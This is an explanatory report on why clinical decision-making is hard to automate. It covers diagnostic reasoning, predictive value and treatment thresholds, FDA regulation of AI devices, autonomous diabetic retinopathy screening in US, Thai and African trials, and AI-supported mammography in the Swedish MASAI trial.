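# Automated clinical diagnosis and treatment decisions: why medicine is hard to automate

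## How doctors reach decisions, and what makes the work hard to automate

Clinical decision-making means finding out what is wrong with a patient and choosing what to do about it. Doctors and computer scientists have been trying to automate parts of it since about 1960. Well-known programs of the 1970s relied on medical knowledge that experts entered by hand. Later systems learned from large collections of images and patient records. The newest are language models, which learn from text and can read notes, ask questions and write advice.

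In several 2025 studies, language models matched or beat physicians at diagnosis and treatment planning on written cases, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), which summarises a review of the field by researchers at Stanford and Harvard. Yet very few AI systems make decisions about patients on their own. Part of the reason is the work itself, as one ordinary case shows.

### A patient with chest pain

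A hypothetical 58-year-old man walks into an emergency department with a tight feeling in his chest. The doctor first takes his history, asking when the tightness began, whether it spreads to his arm or jaw, whether a deep breath makes it worse, and which tablets he takes. Then she examines him. She presses along his ribs, because pain that pressing reproduces suggests a strained muscle. She also listens to his heart and lungs, takes his blood pressure in both arms and checks for a swollen calf.

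The doctor uses this to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. His list might include a heart attack, a clot in the lungs, a tear in the wall of the aorta (the body's largest artery), acid reflux and a strained muscle. The doctor ranks them mostly by likelihood, but also considers how dangerous each one is. A tear in the aorta is rare, but the doctor keeps it in mind because it can kill within hours.

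The doctor reorders the list as test results come in. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, takes a few minutes. A blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, takes longer, and a normal result soon after the pain began does little to rule out a heart attack, because the level takes hours to rise. So the doctor gives him aspirin, waits, and draws blood again. If the second result is clearly higher, she adds a blood thinner and calls a cardiologist, who threads a thin tube into the blocked artery and opens it. Weeks later another doctor adjusts the doses, asks about side effects and watches for anything that does not fit the diagnosis.

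Miller (2010) argues in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that diagnosis happens over time, not in a one-time match of findings to a disease name. The clinician learns part of the patient's life story, then gathers findings in sequence, sometimes over a long period, and occasionally starts a treatment partly to see whether the patient responds as expected for the suspected illness. Miller, who spent decades building diagnostic software, concludes that such software should remain an aid to the clinician.

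This one man's case already shows four difficulties for a machine. The information is spread across conversation, physical examination, images and records. Some of it is missing and some is wrong. Errors cause harm, some far more than others. Another patient with the same complaint may need a different decision.

### Scattered signals, missing information

The patient describes the tightness in words, and the doctor finds the sore rib by touch. The ECG is a trace, the troponin result is a number, and his weak kidneys are noted in his electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's notes, test results, drugs and visits. Most medical AI has handled only one of these kinds of information. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of authorised AI-enabled devices, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways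 of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). Radiology suits software well because a scan arrives complete and already digital, whereas a patient's story is neither when the doctor hears it.

Information can also be missing or false. The man calls his pain indigestion. His record lists blood-pressure tablets that he stopped taking in the spring. Nobody has yet asked about the long flight he took last week, which would make a lung clot more likely. A good doctor expects such problems and looks for them, but language models have had trouble doing the same. Handler cites a 2025 study by Johri and colleagues in which models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions, cope with incomplete information or revise a decision. In a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues, models tended to commit firmly to one answer even when the case was ambiguous. Newer models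 have replaced many of those tested, as Handler points out, so the results are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how large it is now.

Early medical programs ran into the same problem. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended treatment for serious infections by applying rules that experts had supplied. According to KubeDojo's *Rules, Experts, and the Knowledge Bottleneck*, it performed well in a bounded evaluation, but it never entered routine care. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered the whole of internal medicine. Its makers wrote a profile for each disease, with 85 findings on average, and gave every finding one score for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often the disease produces it. In 1982 they tested the program on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Miller, one of the three founders,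 judges the performance impressive. But the program had no proper way to represent severity or the order of events. Pain that starts at the navel and moves to the lower right within hours suggests appendicitis, while years of pain on the lower right, with pain at the navel coming later, suggests Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. INTERNIST-1 could distinguish the two only by the words "acute" and "chronic". A single case took the user 60 to 90 minutes and required an account on a computer at Stanford. The team also came to see that few clinicians wanted a program that simply gave them the answer, because most keep some diagnostic ability even in hard cases. INTERNIST-1 never entered routine care either. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference, was a desktop toolkit that a doctor could consult in seconds or minutes.

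Both programs are gone, but researchers still test on written cases, or vignettes. A 2025 review in *JAMA* by Bedi and colleagues covered more than 500 studies of language models in medicine. According to Handler's summary, nearly half tested the models on questions in the style of a medical exam, and only about 5% used real patient data. Very few measured whether a model recognised its own uncertainty. The lack of real patient data matters because whoever writes a vignette has already taken the history, removed the irrelevant parts, and made sure that a right answer exists. A high score on vignettes shows that a model can do the last part of the work, after someone else has gathered the signals and filled the gaps.

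Even at that last stage, the multiple-choice format can overstate a model's ability. In another 2025 paper, Bedi and colleagues altered multiple-choice questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The medical reasoning stayed the same, but accuracy dropped sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third. Researchers have since built harder tests, including simulated health records in which a model must find information, place orders and complete a multi-step task. Handler reports that models that reason at length before answering do better on these tests, but still lose context or confidently follow a wrong path.

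### False alarms and missed cases

A program could fail the man with chest pain by sending him home during a heart attack or by keeping him in hospital overnight for heartburn. The first error may kill him, while the second would waste money, disrupt his sleep and perhaps lead to an invasive test. A single accuracy score counts both errors equally, so medicine uses separate measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom a test clears. To judge how likely a flagged person is to be ill, a doctor needs a third measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all people tested who have the condition.

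Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of the people who take it are ill. Among 1,000 people the results come out like this:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Test clears | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Nine of the 108 alarms are right, or about 8%. The other 99 come from the healthy group, which is so large that a 10% error rate there swamps the true cases. In general,

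positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

and with these numbers that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083.

On a ward where 30% of patients have the condition, 79% of the same test's alarms are right. A developer who reports only sensitivity and specificity therefore hasn't given a hospital enough information to estimate what share of alarms will be right, because that also depends on how common the condition is among its patients. In the bottom row of results, only one of the 892 people whom the test clears is ill. At low prevalence, a fairly ordinary test can be very reliable when it clears people, even if its alarms are often wrong.

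Scoring a test or model requires knowing who is really ill. The method taken as the truth, such as a biopsy or an expert panel, is called the reference standard, and it has errors and gaps of its own. When software flags something on a mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell without a biopsy whether it is a cancer or a harmless shadow. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA made this argument when it rejected a case for exempting some radiology software from its usual review. The agency argued that, for an individual patient, the truth may not be available before a wrong output has already led to a misdiagnosis. If the reference standard is an expert panel, a model with a perfect score has agreed with the panel even where the panel was wrong. If a hospital sends a man home with a diagnosis of indigestion, there may be no reference standard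 unless he comes back.

### When a suspicion is enough to treat

Whether an 8% chance of disease is enough to act on depends on the action. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Call p the probability that the patient has the disease. The benefit, B, is how much better off a patient with the disease is for getting the treatment. The harm, H, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is for getting it. Treating then brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H, and the two balance when

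p × B = (1 − p) × H, which gives p = H / (H + B).

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm. If the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease is nine times the harm of treating one who doesn't, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A doctor who follows this rule will treat a patient whose probability of disease is just over 10%, knowing that almost nine in ten such patients don't have it. The doctor does this because the benefit is so much larger than the harm, though it can look careless to an outsider.

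In the worked example, an alarm at 1% prevalence means an 8% chance of disease, just under the 10% threshold, so the alarm alone does not justify treatment. With the same test and treatment at 2% prevalence, an alarm means a chance of about 16%, which is high enough to treat.

Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing, which splits the scale in three. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without waiting for more data. In between, she should test and let the result decide. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is. The aspirin in the emergency department is an everyday example of treating early, since one dose does little harm to most people and helps considerably in a heart attack. MYCIN worked in a field where thresholds are generally low. *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning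 in Medicine Revisited* explains that the risk of leaving a serious infection untreated typically far outweighs the risk of the drugs. So when MYCIN suspected two infections, it proposed treatment for both and did not need to determine whether they were the same infection.

A blood thinner helps a patient whose chest pain comes from a heart attack or a lung clot, but it can kill one whose pain comes from a torn aorta. The expected harm of giving it therefore depends on which other diagnoses are still possible. A system that accurately estimates the probability of a heart attack supplies only one of the three quantities needed to decide on treatment, and someone still has to put a value on the other two, the benefit and the harm.

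### Patients differ

Those values vary between patients. If the man had a bleeding stomach ulcer last year, a blood thinner is more dangerous for him. If its benefit is now only three times its harm, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. Some patients would accept a high risk of bleeding to avoid a heart attack, and others would not. A program with one fixed cut-off applies the same trade-off to every patient.

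The same disease can also look different in different patients. Older people and people with diabetes can have a heart attack with little or no chest pain. Software that learned mainly from patients with typical symptoms may do badly on them. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the patients or data a model learned from and those it is used on. Buyers often lack the information to check for it. Of 131 clinical evaluations of AI for eye images, only 52% reported the patients' age, 51% their sex and 21% their ethnicity, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices*.

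### Advice and autonomy

How much these difficulties matter depends on whether a clinician reviews the software's output before it is acted on. Decision support software advises a clinician, who makes the decision. An autonomous system's output is acted on without that review. A program that puts "consider lung clot" on the doctor's screen is decision support, but the same program would be autonomous if the hospital let it discharge the man. With decision support, a clinician can catch the mistake, ask about the flight, or notice that the patient looks grey. This protection helps but is imperfect because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Handler mentions studies in which clinicians followed incorrect recommendations even though they could have detected the errors, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI.

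US law builds on the same distinction. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation, provided that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses a medical image or a signal such as an ECG, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. A program that reads scans therefore needs the FDA's permission however modest its role, while one that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a drug may not.

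The FDA's list of authorised AI devices, as updated on September 4, 2026, has 1,614 entries. Alshahrani found that annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Each new version of a product can get its own entry, and merging the versions leaves 1,195 distinct devices. About 96% came through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This requires much less than showing that patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for the devices cleared up to December 2025 and could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial. Three had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. According to Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based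 Medical Devices*, none of the devices on the list uses a language model or other generative AI.

Few of these devices act without a clinician by any count, but the list doesn't record autonomy, so it can't give an exact number. The best count covers image reading. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) classified the intended role of 104 products that the FDA cleared between 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% only do triage, moving suspicious scans up the queue for a human to read sooner, and another 19% mark places on the image for the reader to check. Autonomous reading existed only for diabetic eye disease, where three such systems now have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Outside imaging, some insulin pumps adjust doses without a clinician approving each one.

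Regulators are starting to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a scheme that would grade generative AI products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes. In Europe, software from the German company Vara has been certified since September 2026 to report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026).

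The mammogram software and the American eye systems both do a narrow job, using one kind of image to sort people into those who need a specialist and those who do not. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" eye systems work without a physician reviewing the photograph at the point of care, and that a positive result leads to a referral rather than a final diagnosis. Contractual liability for the reading passes from the clinician to the manufacturer, which is still rare in medicine.

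## Screening for diabetic eye disease without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, caused by years of high blood sugar. The retina's small blood vessels weaken, bulge and leak. Later, fragile new vessels may grow and bleed, a stage called proliferative retinopathy. Fluid can also collect in the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision, and this swelling is called macular oedema. Laser treatment and injections into the eye work best before the patient notices symptoms, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations for people with diabetes, usually once a year. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), fewer than half of Americans with diabetes follow this schedule, and more than 24,000 lose some vision to the disease each year.

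An eye doctor doesn't have to see the patient in person to screen for diabetic eye disease, because a fundus camera can photograph the retina through the pupil. The damage appears in the photograph as small red dots where vessels bulge, blots where they have bled, and yellowish deposits where fat has leaked out. Screening programmes had been sending such photographs to specialists elsewhere for years before software could read them.

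### What IDx-DR does

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. It is for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and ordinary staff in a family doctor's practice can operate it.

The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. A first algorithm checks only whether the pictures have good enough focus, colour balance and exposure, and whether they show the right part of the retina. Within seconds it shows the operator what kind of problem there is. After three failed attempts, the operator puts in drops to widen the pupils and can try three more times. If the pictures still fail, the software outputs "insufficient quality"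 and gives no result about the disease.

Good pictures go on to a second algorithm, which has a separate detector for each type of damage. Most of the detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another program combines their findings and reports whether more than mild retinopathy was detected. Macular oedema counts as more than mild. Patients with a positive result need a referral to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result should come back in a year. The software doesn't grade the severity of the disease or recommend treatment.

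### The trial behind the authorisation

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices in 2017. Abràmoff, an eye doctor and computer scientist, ran the company that paid for the trial. To guard against interference, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until the end. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

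The reference standard was much more thorough than a family practice could manage. Professional photographers took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of each retina, and made an OCT scan, which uses light to measure the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded every set of photographs, and the majority decided.

For 819 people there was both a reference grade and a result from the software:

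| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software clears | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7% against a target of 82.5%. The software could read the pictures of 96.1% of the people who had a reference grade, though almost a quarter needed pupil-dilating drops.

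Most of the cases the software missed were milder. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people, and the software flagged 37 of them, including all 16 with proliferative retinopathy. About 73% of its positive results were correct. That figure would be lower in most practices, because partway through the trial the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. In a practice where 10% of patients have more than mild disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only about half the positive results were correct.

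Ophthalmologists often miss diabetic eye disease when they examine patients themselves. In three earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists who looked into the eye with a lens and a light found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. The expert readers missed cases too. OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, but the readers had recognised it from the photographs in only six. The software flagged 16 of the 19.

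The trial's headline figures don't reflect two weaknesses. The trial found no significant difference in accuracy by race, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, far too few to show whether accuracy differs for them. The software also screens for only one disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a "not detected" result. An ophthalmologist examining those eyes might have noticed the enlargement, but a patient told "not detected" may conclude that their eyes are healthy.

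Hutton (2024) reports in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* that EyeArt, a later competitor, reached 96.0% sensitivity and 88.0% specificity. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) describes three pivotal studies of a third system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients.

### Getting the examination done

Accurate screening does little for patients who never have the examination. The ACCESS trial, published as *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested whether software could get more patients examined. The researchers randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a children's diabetes centre to either an autonomous AI examination during their visit or a referral to an eye doctor plus education. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed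 an eye examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

The design nearly guaranteed the 100% completion rate, since patients were examined while they were already in the building. A device that needs no specialist makes this possible, which is still its practical advantage. The software gave 25 of the 81 patients an abnormal result, but only 16 of them went on to see an eye doctor. Some of the 25 results were probably false alarms, because retinopathy is uncommon in young people with diabetes. *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* puts its prevalence at 3% to 6% in those with type 1 and 9% to 14% in those with early type 2.

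### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand looked like an ideal place for screening software. It had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, and the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of the patients every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. Google had a model that could assess the pictures in minutes. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) found that the model caught 97% of the cases that needed referral on stored images from the Thai national programme, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders.

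Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describe what happened when 11 clinics started using the system. Beede, a Google researcher, and her team visited the clinics over eight months, watched the nurses work and interviewed them. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The model did not grade pictures below a set quality, which excluded more than a fifth of them, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. The software also had to upload each picture for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours, and that people had been waiting since six in the morning.

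When the system rejected a picture, the patient was referred to a specialist and had to visit another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's wages or finding someone with a car. Nurses found this hard to justify when the picture looked healthy to them, and they spent time retaking or editing photographs so the system would accept them. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part at all because of the travel and cost.

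The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable pictures together with the patients' records and referred only those who needed it, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This spared patients unnecessary trips and put a doctor back into the process for the cases the software could not handle.

The nurses did see advantages in the system. Several were frustrated that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and hoped matching results from the software would back them up. Patients with a positive result could also get a referral the same day.

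### When the software declines to answer

The refusals were a sensible safety feature. A dark patch or blur in a picture can hide damage, and many people whose eyes photograph badly have cataracts. In the pivotal trial of IDx-DR, 10 of the 33 people whose pictures the software rejected had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher rate than among everyone else. If the practices had sent all 33 home as healthy, the programme would have caught 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. Referring all 33 would have raised this to 183, or 88%, but led to 23 unnecessary visits to a specialist.

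Referring every patient whose images the device can't grade is worthwhile at a 4% refusal rate. At 20% or more, it leads to many extra visits, and each one is harder for a rural patient than for someone living near an eye hospital. The harm of a false alarm therefore depends on where the patient lives, although the device was designed as if that harm were close to zero.

Sensitivity and specificity usually cover only the pictures that the software graded, so a developer can improve both by setting a stricter limit on picture quality. The share of patients who get a result therefore needs to be reported alongside them. This share can be low in rich countries too. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, put AI cameras into 20 of its clinics over three years, and only 72% of just over 4,000 examinations gave a usable result, according to *AAO 2026*, a report from an ophthalmology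 conference (Bonavitacola, 2026). That is well below the 96% in the 2018 trial, although the report doesn't name the device.

### What has happened in Thailand and elsewhere since

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) reported a larger study of Google's system in the Thai programme in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. They analysed 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every picture as a precaution. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the software and 95.5% for the specialists. The sites referred 31.5% of all patients, a figure that includes referrals for ungradable pictures and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy. The model that had caused so much trouble in the clinics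 was therefore at least as good as specialists at reading the pictures. But the study didn't test the software working alone, because a specialist looked at every image.

In a comment published with the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) objected that the benefits of an immediate result, such as more patients turning up for their referral, were "implied but unproven". They added that there might be no specialist care for the extra patients the software found.

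Two randomised trials have since answered the first objection. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes one in Rwanda, where researchers screened 827 people and randomised the 275 whom the AI marked for referral. Of those who heard the result at once, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. The difference was barely statistically significant. A larger trial in Tanzania, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, found a clearer effect. Among patients whose disease needed referral, 35.9% attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after usual screening, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Even with AI, almost two thirds of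 these patients had not seen a specialist in that time. Neither result shows that fewer people went blind, which would take years to measure.

Google licensed its model to firms in India and Thailand in 2024, with a plan for 6 million screenings over ten years at no cost to patients, according to its article *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. By March 2026, the model had been used for more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia (Hassidim and Chou, 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up*).

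The model has also been checked in ordinary use, which few medical AI products have. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a random sample of 4,537 from more than 600,000 Indian patients. For severe or worse retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The model graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so it didn't pass any of them as healthy. Most of the authors work for Google or for Aravind, the Indian eye hospital that helped develop the model.

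### Why this task could be automated

The evidence about the man with chest pain was scattered, but for retinopathy nearly everything needed for the decision is in a few photographs of the eye, taken in a standard way. Nobody has to ask the patient anything, partly because the trial excluded anyone with blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of sight. The software screens people without symptoms, and a patient who has symptoms still needs a doctor.

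The profession had also agreed on how to grade the disease. The ETDRS research scale has 15 steps, and a simpler international scale has five, according to *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* (2026). Guidelines tie the grades to actions, so a grade of "more than mild" already calls for a referral. Developers could train and test their software on large sets of graded photographs. But the agreement has limits, and in a Dutch study of IDx-DR, sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on which grading standard the researchers used, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

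Mild or moderate retinopathy also usually takes years to threaten sight, so if one screening misses it, next year's photograph can still catch it. A missed heart attack, by contrast, can kill the same day. This second chance exists only for patients who come back, so it protects least the people the device is meant to reach, those who skip their examinations.

The action that follows a result also makes screening easier to automate. At worst, a false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye specialist, who examines the patient before treating anything. The software never has to weigh a drug's benefit against its harm for a particular person, and the same rule suits nearly everyone. When it can't tell whether a patient has the disease, it can safely refer them. Referral stops being an easy default if there is no specialist or the nearest one is a day's travel away. That is what went wrong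 in Thailand, where the software read the images well.

### Why so few clinics use it

American use was very low for years after the authorisation. Hutton describes a study by Shah and colleagues, which found that only 0.09% of almost 5 million people with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations received AI eye screening between 2021, when it got its own billing code, and the end of 2023. The rate barely moved over that period, from 58 to 58.6 uses per 100,000 patients, while the older kind of remote screening, in which a person reads the photograph, grew by 185%. No equally broad count exists for the years since. The manufacturer of LumineticsCore reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but the number of clinics is a poor measure of how often they use it.

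The growth of human reading over those years suggests that clinics wanted to photograph eyes and that a shortage of specialists to read the pictures was not what held most of them back. Software replaces the reader, but the clinic must still buy a camera, find a room and a trained member of staff, fit the photographs into a busy visit, connect the device to its health records, and arrange for a specialist to take the patients who test positive. In the interview *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026), Grayson Armstrong, who leads the Boston programme, names cost, staffing and the time it takes to capture the images as the obstacles in overstretched clinics.

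Payment covers little of this. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, had a national price of $45.75 for an autonomous eye screening in 2023. That is generous for medical AI, since none of the other AI services in Manatt's analysis had a fixed national price. But if all of the roughly 4,000 examinations in Boston had earned that amount, they would have brought in about $183,000, or roughly $9,000 for each clinic over as much as three years. This income has to pay for the camera, the software and the staff, although grants paid for the cameras in Boston. Each clinic there had at least 500 patients with diabetes, but the clinics averaged only about 200 examinations.

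Some of these burdens are easing. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* reports that AEYE Health, the maker of AEYE-DS, says its portable system now works inside Epic, a widely used health record, so staff can order the examination and get the result there in under a minute. A faster result doesn't speed up the referral that follows, and in both the American and the Tanzanian trials many patients with an abnormal result never reached a specialist.

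## Reading mammograms with fewer radiologists

Breast screening is much like screening for diabetic eye disease. People without symptoms have a standard set of pictures taken, in this case breast X-rays called mammograms, and the only decision is whether to send them for more tests. But the Thai clinics had too few specialists to read their eye photographs, while most European breast programmes have two radiologists examine every mammogram.

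### Two radiologists for every scan

In double reading, the two radiologists work separately, and each catches some cancers that the other misses. In Germany, if either reader is suspicious, both meet a senior colleague in a consensus conference and decide whether to recall the woman for ultrasound, further X-rays or other tests. The European Commission's breast cancer initiative, ECIBC, makes only a conditional recommendation for double reading over single reading, based on evidence of moderate certainty.

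Nearly all of this effort goes into confirming that women don't have breast cancer. The German programme recalls about 42 of every 1,000 women it screens and finds breast cancer in about 6 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, and recent guidelines that extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies will add to their work. Software that could pick out the scans that need only one reader, or none, would save them a lot of time.

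### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The first randomised trial of this idea was MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled almost 106,000 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

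Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women and overruled the software on the rest.

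The results for screening and the two years afterwards were:

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the radiologists found 76 more cancers, a rise of 29%, raised seven more false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings. They probably saved less than 44% of their time, because the readings they skipped were second looks at low-scoring scans, which tend to be quick. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the software had labelled normal and 30 seconds on scans it had not labelled.

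The MASAI trial used one make of X-ray machine, one AI system and 16 mostly experienced radiologists, in a programme that recalls unusually few women. Other studies have found less benefit. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found almost identical detection rates with AI and with double reading. Among the studies that used AI to sort scans by risk, MASAI was the only clear outlier.

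### Interval cancers and overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The woman may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without benefit. Doctors treat nearly every cancer they find, so they can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue and in some women never will.

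A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. They are typically more aggressive than cancers found at screening. If a new way of reading mammograms finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should be diagnosed between rounds. Finding more harmless cancers would not lower this number.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported MASAI's final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly met that target. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported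 mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces the journal's press material, reports a 12% reduction as a finding. The AI group also had fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and aggressive subtypes (43 against 59) among its interval cancers. These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small and the researchers presented them only as description.

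Better reading could not have prevented most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share held in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI were visible at screening, so 11 fewer interval cancers would be a sizeable part of the possible improvement. But with so few cases, chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

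Overdiagnosis remains an open question. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Randomisation should have made the groups alike, so they probably had about the same number of cancers at the start. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but doctors found only 11 fewer in that group afterwards, which leaves 65 extra diagnoses. The next screening round would probably have found some of these, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. If the group without AI catches up in later rounds, most of the extra cancers were early finds, and if the gap persists, many were overdiagnosed.

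MASAI's sensitivity figures don't settle this either. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, counting cancers that appeared between screening rounds as missed. Finding a harmless cancer at screening raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one.
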